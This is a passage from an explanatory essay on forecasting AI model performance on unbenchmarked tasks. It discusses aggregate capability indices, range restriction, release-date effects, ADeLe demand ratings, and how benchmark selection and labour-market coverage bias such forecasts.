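Tests that hold out known benchmarks help a developer who wants to avoid running forty benchmarks on every release, but they don't show whether aggregate scores predict performance on kinds of tasks nobody has benchmarked.

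Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, give a sense of how much the earlier results contribute. They took part in a competition to predict whether an AI system would answer each question of an unfamiliar benchmark correctly. In preparation, they compared several ways to estimate a system's accuracy before seeing any of its answers, using 277 pairings of a system with one of 24 benchmarks:

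| Estimate based on | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A guess of 50% every time | 19.7 |
| The system's level on other benchmarks | 20.3 |
| The system's level, plus other systems' results on this benchmark | 14.3 |

Knowing how strong a system was did not help the forecaster at all without results from other systems on the same benchmark. One would expect this from the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Shan and colleagues had few results for many of the systems. Better data on a system might make its general strength more useful for forecasting, but the forecaster still wouldn't know how difficult the benchmark was.

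Forecasts of which system would score higher did much better. In a separate check on 44 recent systems, Shan and colleagues used published scores on other benchmarks to order pairs of systems, and got 83% of the pairs right. These were ordinary public benchmarks, and many probably resemble others in the same table, so the figure may be lower for an unfamiliar kind of task. Still, the contrast suggests that a forecaster can often tell which system will do better without knowing how hard the task is.

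### How a wide spread of models flatters a forecast

A figure like 83% also depends on which models are compared. Mixing old and new models makes any sensible forecast look accurate, and correlations fall when the comparison is limited to similar models.

This is range restriction, and it has a standard formula. If r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of aggregate scores in a narrower group divided by the spread in the full group, the correlation in the narrower group is

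r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose that the aggregate score has a correlation of 0.90 with a new test, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The part of the test score that the aggregate predicts then has a standard deviation of 0.90, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.44. If we keep only models with similar aggregate scores, so that the standard deviation of those scores falls to 0.30, the standard deviation of the predicted part falls to 0.27, but that of the errors stays at 0.44. The test scores of these models then have a standard deviation of about 0.51, and their correlation with the aggregate is 0.27/0.51, or about 0.53.

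If scores follow a bell curve, changing only which models are compared lowers the share of pairs the forecast ranks correctly from about 86% to 68%. The formula gives only a rough guide for real benchmarks, because it assumes a straight-line relationship with errors of the same size at every level of capability. Psychologists who study hiring face the same problem, because they can see job performance only for the applicants a firm hired.

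By the same calculation, Zhu's 77% of variance explained would fall to about 23% for a group of models with 30% as much variance. The typical error would stay the same, but it would be large compared with the differences between the models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report results that show this effect directly. Their method correctly ordered 83.8% of all pairs of models on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose scores were at least five points apart, which made up about three quarters of the total. These figures imply that it correctly ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs, barely better than chance. That estimate is approximate because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks, but the difference between the closer pairs and the rest is large.

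Average errors in percentage points are less affected than correlations when the range of models narrows. If Krumdick and colleagues' system has an error of just under 7 points across models ranging from half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1, it may well have a similar error within a narrower group. That would be accurate enough to tell whether a model will score nearer 40% or 80%, but it would be little help in choosing between two models 3 points apart.

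### The part that release dates explain

Much of the spread in these tables comes from differences in release date, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variance in the main factor (R² = 0.505).

Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, subtracted it, and repeated the factor analysis on the differences. A model now counted as strong only if it scored above the trend for its release date. The first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

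The 95% interval for that fall of 14.9 percentage points runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so it includes no change. With one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points. In a group of 58 models with known training compute, it was 16.5 points, but 9.3 when Zhu adjusted for compute as well as date. All these estimates are falls, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain. Even after the adjustment for date, one dominant factor still appeared in the standard test, so scores don't rise together only because newer models are better.

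Subtracting the trend over release dates removes some of the real progress developers have made, along with whatever else changed over time. It is more useful for a forecaster to know whether benchmark scores add any information beyond release date. They clearly do in Zhu's prediction test, where the average of the other benchmarks predicted far better than timing and scale.

However, Zhu adjusted for date in the factor analysis but not in the prediction test, so the study does not show how well the average would predict differences between models from the same few months. Shan and colleagues' results suggest that date is a hard baseline to beat on new benchmarks. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate systems' scores on eight benchmarks that came out after its training data ended. Its estimates ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than ranking the newer system higher did,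 a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What a test of a new task type would need

A stricter test would remove every model's results on the target task, so the forecaster would have to estimate its difficulty from other information. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) comes close to this with mathematics problems in many languages. The researchers left out one language at a time, fitted a formula to the others, and used the missing language's features to predict how models would perform in it. They predicted its average difficulty to within 3.2 percentage points and a particular model's score to within about 6.

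Forecasters can sometimes predict the level of performance without any results on the target. Predicting which model would do worse than expected was harder. The language features accounted for 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the variance in how particular models departed from the general pattern. One model, Apertus-70B, scored 23% in English when the formula predicted 75%. The test also involved a new language but a familiar type of task, since the forecaster knew how models did on the same kind of mathematics in other languages.

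For a wholly new task type, the researchers would also have to remove every similar benchmark from the aggregate score. Even withholding all four of Zhu's work-like benchmarks would not be enough, because it would leave in Terminal-Bench Hard, which is closely related to one of them. Zhu classed it as scientific coding but acknowledges that it could have gone in either group. A forecast that used it would still draw on a familiar type of task.

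The forecasters would then have to record their predictions, including a range for the new task's difficulty and slope, before anyone ran it. The test should include several models of similar strength from the same period, to show whether the aggregate score can do more than tell old models from new ones. Forecasts based on the aggregate score should have to beat two simple baselines, ranking models by release date and guessing the same score for all of them. Predictions of the models' ranking and of their actual scores should be graded separately, since Shan and colleagues' results suggest that a forecast can do well on one and fail on the other.

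Finally, the test would need many new task types. Running 100 models on one new benchmark gives 100 results, but they all depend on the difficulty of that benchmark, so most of the level forecasts will look good or bad depending on whether the forecaster guessed it correctly. The results would show a lot about whether the ranking carried over to that task, but almost nothing about how well the forecaster could judge the difficulty of the next one.

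## Predicting from what a task demands

A forecaster who has no results on a task can still read it and judge what it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method based on this idea, called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A language model rates how much of each ability a question requires, and a predictor uses the ratings to estimate whether a given AI model will answer correctly.

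ADeLe is the main alternative to a single capability score. It scores each model on 18 abilities and estimates the difficulty of questions from their text. Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, it doesn't need other models' results to estimate difficulty.

### Demand profiles

The method starts with 18 rubrics, each a written scale from 0 to "5 or above" with example questions at every level. Eleven rubrics cover thinking skills, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe (which the paper calls "mind modelling"). Five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a four-option multiple-choice question.

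A question's ratings form its demand profile. For example, the paper suggests that a puzzle about what follows from "all A are B, some B are C" and similar statements might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for mind modelling.

The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every rubric. At level 3, a random group of 1,000 people should nearly always include someone who can answer the question. At level 4, it takes a group of 10,000.

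OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per rubric, with three people on each question, and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers' final ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. The researchers' agreement with each other before the discussion was 0.83.

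### Ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions. To measure one of a model's abilities, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was rated higher, and plotted the model's success rate at each level. The success rate usually falls as the demand rises, so they fitted a downward S-curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right.

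Each model's 18 abilities form its ability profile. The calculation uses only that model's answers, so testing a new model doesn't change the other models' profiles. The profiles differ in sensible ways. Larger models have more knowledge, while reasoning models are better at logic and quantitative problems, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at mind modelling.

### Two models with the same average

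A made-up example shows what a profile can add to an average. Suppose a new task consists of questions about a negotiation, where the model has to deduce what each party knows. For brevity, the example includes only four of the 18 demands.

| | Logic | Mind modelling | Natural science | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of the new task | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ability of model X | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
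| Ability of model Y | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If the existing benchmarks tested each ability separately, with equal numbers of level 4 questions, both models would average 50%. An aggregate score would therefore predict a tie on the new task.

Zhou and colleagues describe a simple formula that compares the profiles directly. It applies the logistic function to each gap between ability a and demand d, then takes a generalised mean of the n results:

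S = [(σ(a₁ − d₁)^r + … + σ(aₙ − dₙ)^r) / n]^(1/r)

The full version also includes the chance of guessing correctly. The number r controls how much a single weakness matters. When r is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and as r approaches 0, it approaches a geometric mean, which one low value can pull down further.

Model X gets 73% for each of the two demanding skills and 88% for each kind of knowledge. Model Y gets 27% and 98%. The geometric mean is 80% for X and 51% for Y, so the profiles predict that X will clearly outperform Y. On a task that demands much knowledge and little reasoning, Y would score higher under the same formula.

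The paper's main results come from a different predictor, a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. The researchers trained a separate forest for each model on the questions' demand ratings and the model's right and wrong answers. The forest does not take an ability profile as input because it can learn the model's strengths and weaknesses from those answers.

The forecaster doesn't need other models' results on the new task, but does need its questions, or at least realistic samples of them, and the model's answers to thousands of other questions. A rater reads the new questions to estimate how demanding they are, and the model's earlier answers show how well it handles those demands. A shorter version of the question set has 6,179 items, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small test sets.

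### How well it predicts

The 15 models ranged from Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model that got 10% of the questions right, to o1, which got 84%. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues held out individual questions, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks.

They compared the demand ratings with two predictors that use a question's wording. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The other was a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text.

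Discrimination is the AUC, as in Shang and colleagues' study, so random guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the actual success rates. If a model answers correctly 75% of the time when the forecast is 70%, the error for those forecasts is five percentage points.

| Held out | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
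| Questions | AUC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions | Calibration error (points) | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Tasks | AUC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Tasks | Calibration error (points) | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Benchmarks | AUC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| Benchmarks | Calibration error (points) | 3.7 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

These figures are averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The demand ratings have little or no advantage in discrimination on new questions from familiar tasks, but a clear advantage on new benchmarks. In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author concedes that the AUC gain over the trained Llama is small when whole tasks are held out, and puts more emphasis on calibration.

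Good calibration is valuable because averaging the probabilities for all the questions in a benchmark gives a forecast of the model's score on it. Forecasts for individual benchmarks can still be off by more than the calibration error of 3.7 points, because forecasts that are too high on one benchmark can cancel out forecasts that are too low on another.

Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The predictor's AUC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on held-out questions to 0.83 on held-out benchmarks, while its AUC for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since strong models fail too rarely for the predictor to learn when they will fail. This is a bigger problem for today's models, which are much stronger than o1.

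The simple formula did worse than the random forest. With the best of the three values of r the researchers tried, its AUC was 0.757 and its calibration error was 10.6 points, even though they had estimated the abilities from the same set of questions.

All of these tests measure how well we can predict which questions a model will get right. An aggregate score cannot predict this without information about each question's difficulty, because it otherwise gives the model the same chance on every question. The tests do not show that demand ratings are better than an aggregate score at predicting which of two models will do better on a new benchmark.

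### How new the held-out tasks were

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) announced the version of the paper that *Nature* published in April. The title is accurate, but many of the unseen tasks closely resembled tasks in the training data.

Fourteen of the 63 tasks are subjects from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. When the researchers held out its physics questions, the predictor could still learn from chemistry and engineering questions in the same format. Even when a whole benchmark is held out, the predictor can often learn from similar ones. Six of the 20 benchmarks come from a single collection about time and dates, and four others come from a collection of exam questions. The chemistry benchmark, which includes designing molecules from a description, is probably the least similar to the others.

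The tasks hardly varied in format. Every task was a written question with an answer that a language model could check, and the researchers excluded tasks that required long passages or had several valid answers. They also removed questions that seemed ambiguous or subjective, had doubtful answer keys, or led two AI graders to disagree. These steps, with a few technical exclusions, cut the set from 21,996 questions to 16,108. This filtering makes sense for measuring ability, but it makes the held-out questions more clear-cut than most new work.

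The benchmark test is still closer to forecasting an untested task type than the earlier studies of English-language benchmarks were, because the predictor had no results from any model on the target. It shows that demand ratings can carry over to new subjects and styles of question. It is much weaker evidence that they would carry over to tasks that require a model to act over many steps.

### What has to hold for a new task

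A forecast from demand ratings depends on whether the rubrics cover the abilities the task requires. The first version of the rubrics leaves out images, robotics and most kinds of navigation, and the co-author's essay lists planning and execution among the abilities still to be added. If a job mainly required keeping track of a project for several weeks, it might get low demand ratings on the existing rubrics, and the forecast of a model's performance would then be too high.

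The essay also states a broader assumption, that a universal set of cognitive abilities exists and that the research literature already covers it well. Performance may also depend on propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. A model could have every ability a task requires and still do badly because it tends to take unnecessary risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the rubrics in work on measuring propensities.

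The AI rater also has to apply the rubrics correctly. Its agreement with the researchers shows that both read the rubrics similarly, but the levels could still be wrong. For instance, the paper suggests that the Sally-Anne test might be a level 4 for mind modelling. In this test, a child has to predict that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see someone move it. Most five-year-olds pass, so the test can't be level 4 if that level means only a tiny fraction of people succeed. The essay lists calibration against real human populations as future work.

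A correct rating can also leave out things that affect a model's answer. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) note that two similar wordings of a question would usually get the same ratings even if a model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly.

Finally, the demands have to combine in the new task as they did in the old ones. In the negotiation example, model Y's predicted chance of success is 63% with an ordinary average and 51% with the geometric mean. If the task required four steps, one for each ability, and failing any step meant failing the task, the chance of success would be the product of the four probabilities, which is 7% for Y and 41% for X. X ranks above Y under all three rules, but the predicted success rates depend heavily on which rule is right.

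A random forest can learn the rule from data, but only for combinations of demands like those in its training questions. For other combinations, it bases its predictions on the nearest training cases. The existing questions leave large gaps. For example, only about 300 are available for estimating mind modelling. Zhou and colleagues expect that wider coverage would make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

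### Chosen abilities or statistical factors

ADeLe's developers chose the 18 dimensions in advance, drawing on research into human, animal and artificial intelligence. Factor analysis instead derives dimensions from the models' scores. In an essay advocating ADeLe, the ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI models because it needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests.

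The argument about populations matters more for untested tasks. Factor analysis relies on differences between models' scores, so it cannot detect an ability that every model of a generation has, or one that they all lack. A new task might depend on an ability they all lack. Every model would then fail, and the factors would not have predicted this. A rubric could at least record that the task requires the ability, if someone had written a rubric for it.

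The ADeLe Team also points out that published analyses disagree on the number of factors. One study found three, another found one, and Epoch AI found two components. The team makes a similar complaint about the ECI, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data.

The essay is less convincing in its claim that one to three factors are incompatible with the "jaggedness" of AI models, their uneven strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's first component left about half of the variance unexplained, which is easily enough to allow for uneven strengths.

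A few factors can already predict performance well, as they did in the tests by Ruan and colleagues and by Krumdick and colleagues. ADeLe also predicted almost as well with only six of its 19 inputs, with an AUC of 0.742 on held-out benchmarks compared with 0.747 for the full set. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little as long as researchers then build predictive models and select the dimensions that work.

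Much of the predictive power comes from ratings of things people wouldn't normally call abilities. A predictor that used only the ratings for unusualness, length and unguessability achieved more than half of the full set's improvement over guessing on held-out benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.644. The other 16 ratings alone reached 0.731, so the two groups carry much of the same information. Part of what the rater provides may just be a decent estimate of how hard a question is.

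Factors have predicted a new model's results on benchmarks that other models have taken, while demand ratings have predicted a known model's results on benchmarks that no model in the training data has taken. The second problem is closer to forecasting unbenchmarked work, and the success of a few factors on the first is little evidence of how they would do on the second. But the six-input result suggests that a forecaster may not need 18 dimensions for either problem. The co-author's essay recommends factor analysis to anyone who mainly wants a small set of uncorrelated dimensions, and suggests that the most accurate predictor might be a trained language model that also uses demand ratings.

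### A four-axis version of the ECI

A Bayesian version of the ECI, published in September 2026, gives each model four abilities instead of one but still estimates them from benchmark scores. Its developers wanted to put people and AI models on the same scale, and a single ability could not fit both. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models do the reverse.

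In the new version, each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, one for each ability. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, much as Krumdick and colleagues' does, and its S-curve starts at the score expected from random guessing. The developers named the four abilities after the benchmarks most closely tied to them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks such as software projects), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

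Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The developers also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two gave worse predictions. These results don't show that abilities actually compensate for each other, since there may be too little data to tell.

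Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The developers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that new releases in a family tend to improve on earlier ones. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes, although four placed the human groups differently.

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability. Some of that improvement must come from including people, whose pattern of scores is very different from the models', so the gain may be smaller for forecasts about AI models alone.

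The extra axes also add unknowns when nobody has benchmarked a task. A forecaster would have to guess a difficulty and four weights, instead of a difficulty and a slope. Otherwise, the forecaster would have to find a way to estimate the difficulty and weights from the questions, as ADeLe does for its demands.

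## Which tasks get turned into benchmarks

Held-out tests of factor models and demand ratings show how well these methods work on the kinds of tasks people turn into benchmarks. We could expect the methods to work as well on other tasks if benchmark designers picked tasks at random, but they rarely do.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, in which designers define a set of possible tasks and draw from it by chance, while 39.3% used at least some convenience sampling, taking whatever data is readily available. The review stops in 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it probably misses many of the newer tests of long tasks.

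### What makes a task easy to benchmark

According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), reasoning benchmarks have traditionally used text-only, easy-to-grade tasks that take an expert several hours at most and that human experts still do better than AI models. Designers also prefer tasks that are cheap to produce and have known answers. Each of these preferences leaves some kinds of work out of benchmarks.

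The need for easy grading probably keeps more tasks out of benchmarks than any other constraint. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by checking whether they exactly matched the correct one, while 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching works for a sum or a multiple-choice question, but not for an article about a new dataset, which only a knowledgeable reader can judge. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, points out that human grading would have cost far too much when benchmarks had about a thousand questions. Language models can now grade some open-ended answers, and 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks used them.

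Designers also have to give the model everything it needs, which favours short, self-contained problems. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and one of those tasks was writing a single database query. GDPval's tasks are based on the work of professionals, but the relevant documents are supplied and the model usually has to produce only one document. An employee given the same assignment might first have to work out which files matter and whom to ask about them.

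The preference for text leaves out tasks that people find easy. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. In an informal trial, people seemed to need well under half an hour.

Realistic tasks are expensive too. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that GDPval's questions cost more than $500,000 to produce. Reusing questions that already have answers is much cheaper, and 38.2% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review drew on human exams or other existing sources. But exam questions have their own peculiarities. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score doesn't show that a model can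 handle the same problems with awkward numbers.

A benchmark doesn't need known answers if a computer can check the solutions. Epoch AI built one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from unsolved mathematical problems. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says the hard part is thinking of problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program, a combination he calls somewhat unnatural.

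### Keeping the tasks that models fail

Designers also want headroom, meaning tasks on which current models leave room for improvement. A benchmark becomes less useful when the leading models all score about the same, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call saturation. They compare the gap between the best score and the fifth best with the standard error of that gap:

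R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation = exp(−R²)

Saturation is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had a saturation of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. For a 400-question benchmark where the two scores are 92% and 88%, their method gives a saturation of 0.84, which they class as high, while using all 400 questions gives 0.03, which they class as low. They found that the two methods ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore better supported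 than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), though this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

Saturated benchmarks gradually lose their influence on aggregate scores. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, makes this automatic in an index designed for banks. Each benchmark's weight is the product of how far apart the top ten recent scores are, how many recent models have a score, and how new those models are. If the leading models all reach 95%, the weight falls towards zero. This makes sense for choosing between models, but the index reflects less and less of what they all do well.

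Some benchmarks exist only because the best models fail them. People have built tests from oddities such as counting the r's in "strawberry", and some models still make mistakes like suggesting that someone walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned. Burnham regards these tests as hobby projects and says the most closely watched benchmarks cover more meaningful tasks. But prominent benchmarks have also selected questions because models fail them. According to Hudson, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields, contains only questions that every model its designers tried had got wrong.

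This kind of selection can distort the ranking of models as well as their scores. Suppose two equally strong models each get half of a pool of questions right, and one model's successes are unrelated to the other's. If the designer keeps only the questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% on the finished benchmark and the second scores 50%.

Benchmark designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, which are probably easier for a model than messier work of the same length. They also look for tasks that leave room for scores to improve, which makes benchmarks harder than typical work. Without knowing which effect is larger, a forecaster can't tell whether a model will do better or worse on unbenchmarked work than its benchmark scores suggest.

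### How much work benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of benchmarks with the labour market. It covers 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. The researchers used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to a US Department of Labor catalogue of 1,016 occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

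Most of the benchmark tasks in the study involved computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of American employment by the study's estimate. Wan and colleagues, citing the same study, put mathematics and coding at 39.7% of benchmarking effort and 3.5% of jobs. The two employment figures differ, but both are far below the field's share of benchmark tasks.

The gap isn't simply due to other jobs being physical. Wang and colleagues also estimated how much of each field's work people do on a computer:

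| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

They attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", since benchmark designers favour work that is easy to specify and verify. The tasks also concentrate on a few activities. Many involve getting information or working with computers, which make up only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Very few involve interacting with other people, although most jobs require it.

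Estimates of overall coverage depend on what counts as covered. Wang and colleagues report that the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the fields of work and 85.4% of the activities. These percentages match 13 of the catalogue's 23 job families and 35 of its 41 general activities, so a family seems to count as covered even if very few benchmark tasks belong to it.

Hudson matched 452 benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24. Over 300 benchmarks involved processing information, and about as many involved making decisions and solving problems. None covered negotiating, coaching or staffing. The two studies probably disagree partly because Wang and colleagues listed every activity a task might involve, while Hudson assigned benchmarks by what they mainly measure. The studies also used different benchmarks. Hudson relied on a website that collects published scores, while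 Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of social interaction and two of physical work. Hudson's figure may be more relevant to an aggregate score, because a benchmark can affect the score only if developers or evaluators report results on it.

Coverage can also be poor for abilities that matter to regulators. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) matched 194,955 benchmark questions to 13 capabilities listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. However, the questions came from only six benchmarks, most of them older question-and-answer tests. The researchers left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, as well as SecureBio, a specialist test that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

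Studies of benchmarks often select for convenience, as benchmark makers do when they choose tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in developers' reports, but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and excluded any that used images. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, left out benchmarks that needed human graders or more than one turn of conversation. These choices have practical reasons, but they mean that even studies of how benchmarks relate to each other mostly describe benchmarks that are convenient to study.

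### How selection can make a forecast look too good

A simple formula shows what this could do to a forecast. Let g be an AI model's general capability and s be a strength or weakness specific to one type of task. If both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are unrelated, we can write the model's standardised performance on that type as

x = a·g + √(1 − a²)·s

The weight a is the correlation between general capability and performance on the task type, so general capability explains a² of the variance in that performance. An aggregate score measures general capability with some error, so it could explain at most a².

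Suppose that a is 0.9 for every benchmarked task type and 0.5 for a type nobody has tested. If scores follow a bell curve, the forecasts compare as follows:

| | Benchmarked type | Untested type |
|---|---|---|
| Weight a | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Variance explained by general capability | 81% | 25% |
| Pairs of models in the right order | 86% | 67% |
| Expected result for a model 2 standard deviations above average in general capability | 1.8 above average | 1.0 above average |

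A researcher who hid one benchmark at a time would keep finding that general capability explains about 81% of the variance. Adding more models or more benchmarks of the same kind would only increase their confidence in that figure. Anyone who applied that figure to the untested type of task would greatly overestimate how much the aggregate score can predict, and would expect the strongest models to stand out more than they do.

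The 0.9 is realistic. Under this formula, two task types with the same weight a have a correlation of a² if their specific parts are unrelated. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, which implies a weight of about 0.89. The 0.5 is invented, because nobody knows the typical weight for unbenchmarked work. The coverage studies show that benchmarks neglect management and negotiation, but they don't show that general capability matters less for those tasks.

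Some evidence suggests that the weight stays high when only the subject changes. Wan and colleagues had ten models answer artificial work requests covering 40 detailed activities. They had found plenty of real chatbot conversations for half the activities and too few for the other half. The models ranked similarly on both halves, with an average correlation of 0.86. But all the requests were the kind people type into a chatbot, and a language model judged every answer.

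A change of format may matter more than a change in what is being measured. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect of measuring the same thing on how similarly two benchmarks ranked models (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Some of that difference may come from the refusal tests, which measure behaviour more than ability and sometimes used a language model as the grader. Even so, ordinary benchmarks may agree partly because they share a format, and that part of the agreement wouldn't extend to a task in another format.

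Desai and colleagues also found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that look suspicious. Because the two results were strongly inversely related, a general capability score can't have a strong positive correlation with both.

A weight near 0.9 therefore seems most plausible for new subjects in a familiar format, which might include a quiz on contract law. Negotiating a contract over several weeks is much less like the benchmarks behind an aggregate score, so its weight could be well below 0.9.

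### Sampling from a defined set of tasks

Ideally, researchers would measure how well an aggregate score predicts performance on a random sample of all tasks, but there is no agreed list of tasks to sample from. The Department of Labor's catalogue divides the same American jobs into 41 general activities, 2,087 detailed ones or 18,796 tasks, and a random draw from each list would give a different mix of work. Dividing one programming task into ten would give programming more weight without any change in what programmers do, just as splitting a benchmark in two would give it more weight.

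There is also no agreed way to weight tasks, which could count according to the hours people spend on them, the wages people earn for them, or the harm a failure would cause. The catalogue also omits anything people don't do as a paid job. Whether an aggregate score predicts performance on "tasks in general" therefore has no definite answer. It would predict well if the list included enough exam questions, but might predict badly if many of the tasks were strange puzzles.

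One reply is to choose a narrower target. Adamczewski would rather decide which capabilities matter most and build benchmarks for those than build a benchmark of artificial general intelligence. Paid remote work, for example, is a reasonably well-defined target. The Remote Labor Index takes real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Its designers chose the occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, mostly in knowledge work, so GDPval has a defined target but doesn't sample it at random.

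Wan and colleagues tried to cover the whole catalogue. They searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for work requests, but found enough for only 143 of the 2,087 detailed activities. To fill the gaps, they had a language model write requests as if it were a worker in each occupation. This cost less than $1,000 and produced questions for every activity, though they ran models on only some of them. For activities with both real and artificial questions, the model rankings from the two sets had an average correlation of 0.67. The wider coverage thus made the questions somewhat less realistic, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's questions are better.

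A proper random sample of task types would correct the estimate of how well aggregate scores predict performance. Suppose that a target contains 100 equally important task types, 20 with a weight of 0.9 on general capability and 80 with a weight of 0.5. In a test using only the first 20, general capability would explain 81% of the variance. The average across all 100 is 36%, and a large enough random sample would come close to that. A forecaster could also use the sample to estimate how much difficulty varies across the target. The range for a new task's difficulty would then be based on evidence, although it might still be wide.

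Sampling tasks wouldn't make them easier to test. If researchers sampled a month-long negotiation and dropped it because they couldn't grade it, they would bring back the original bias, much as a survey becomes biased when certain people never answer. Other tasks depend on confidential records or a company's own software. Wan and colleagues identify privacy and proprietary systems as the main obstacles to saving time with chatbots, apart from inherent limits such as the need for physical work. The same obstacles would make those tasks hard to turn into benchmarks.

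A random sample also gives little information about rare tasks. If a task type makes up 1% of the target, a sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of missing it.

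## What human intelligence tests predict about new jobs

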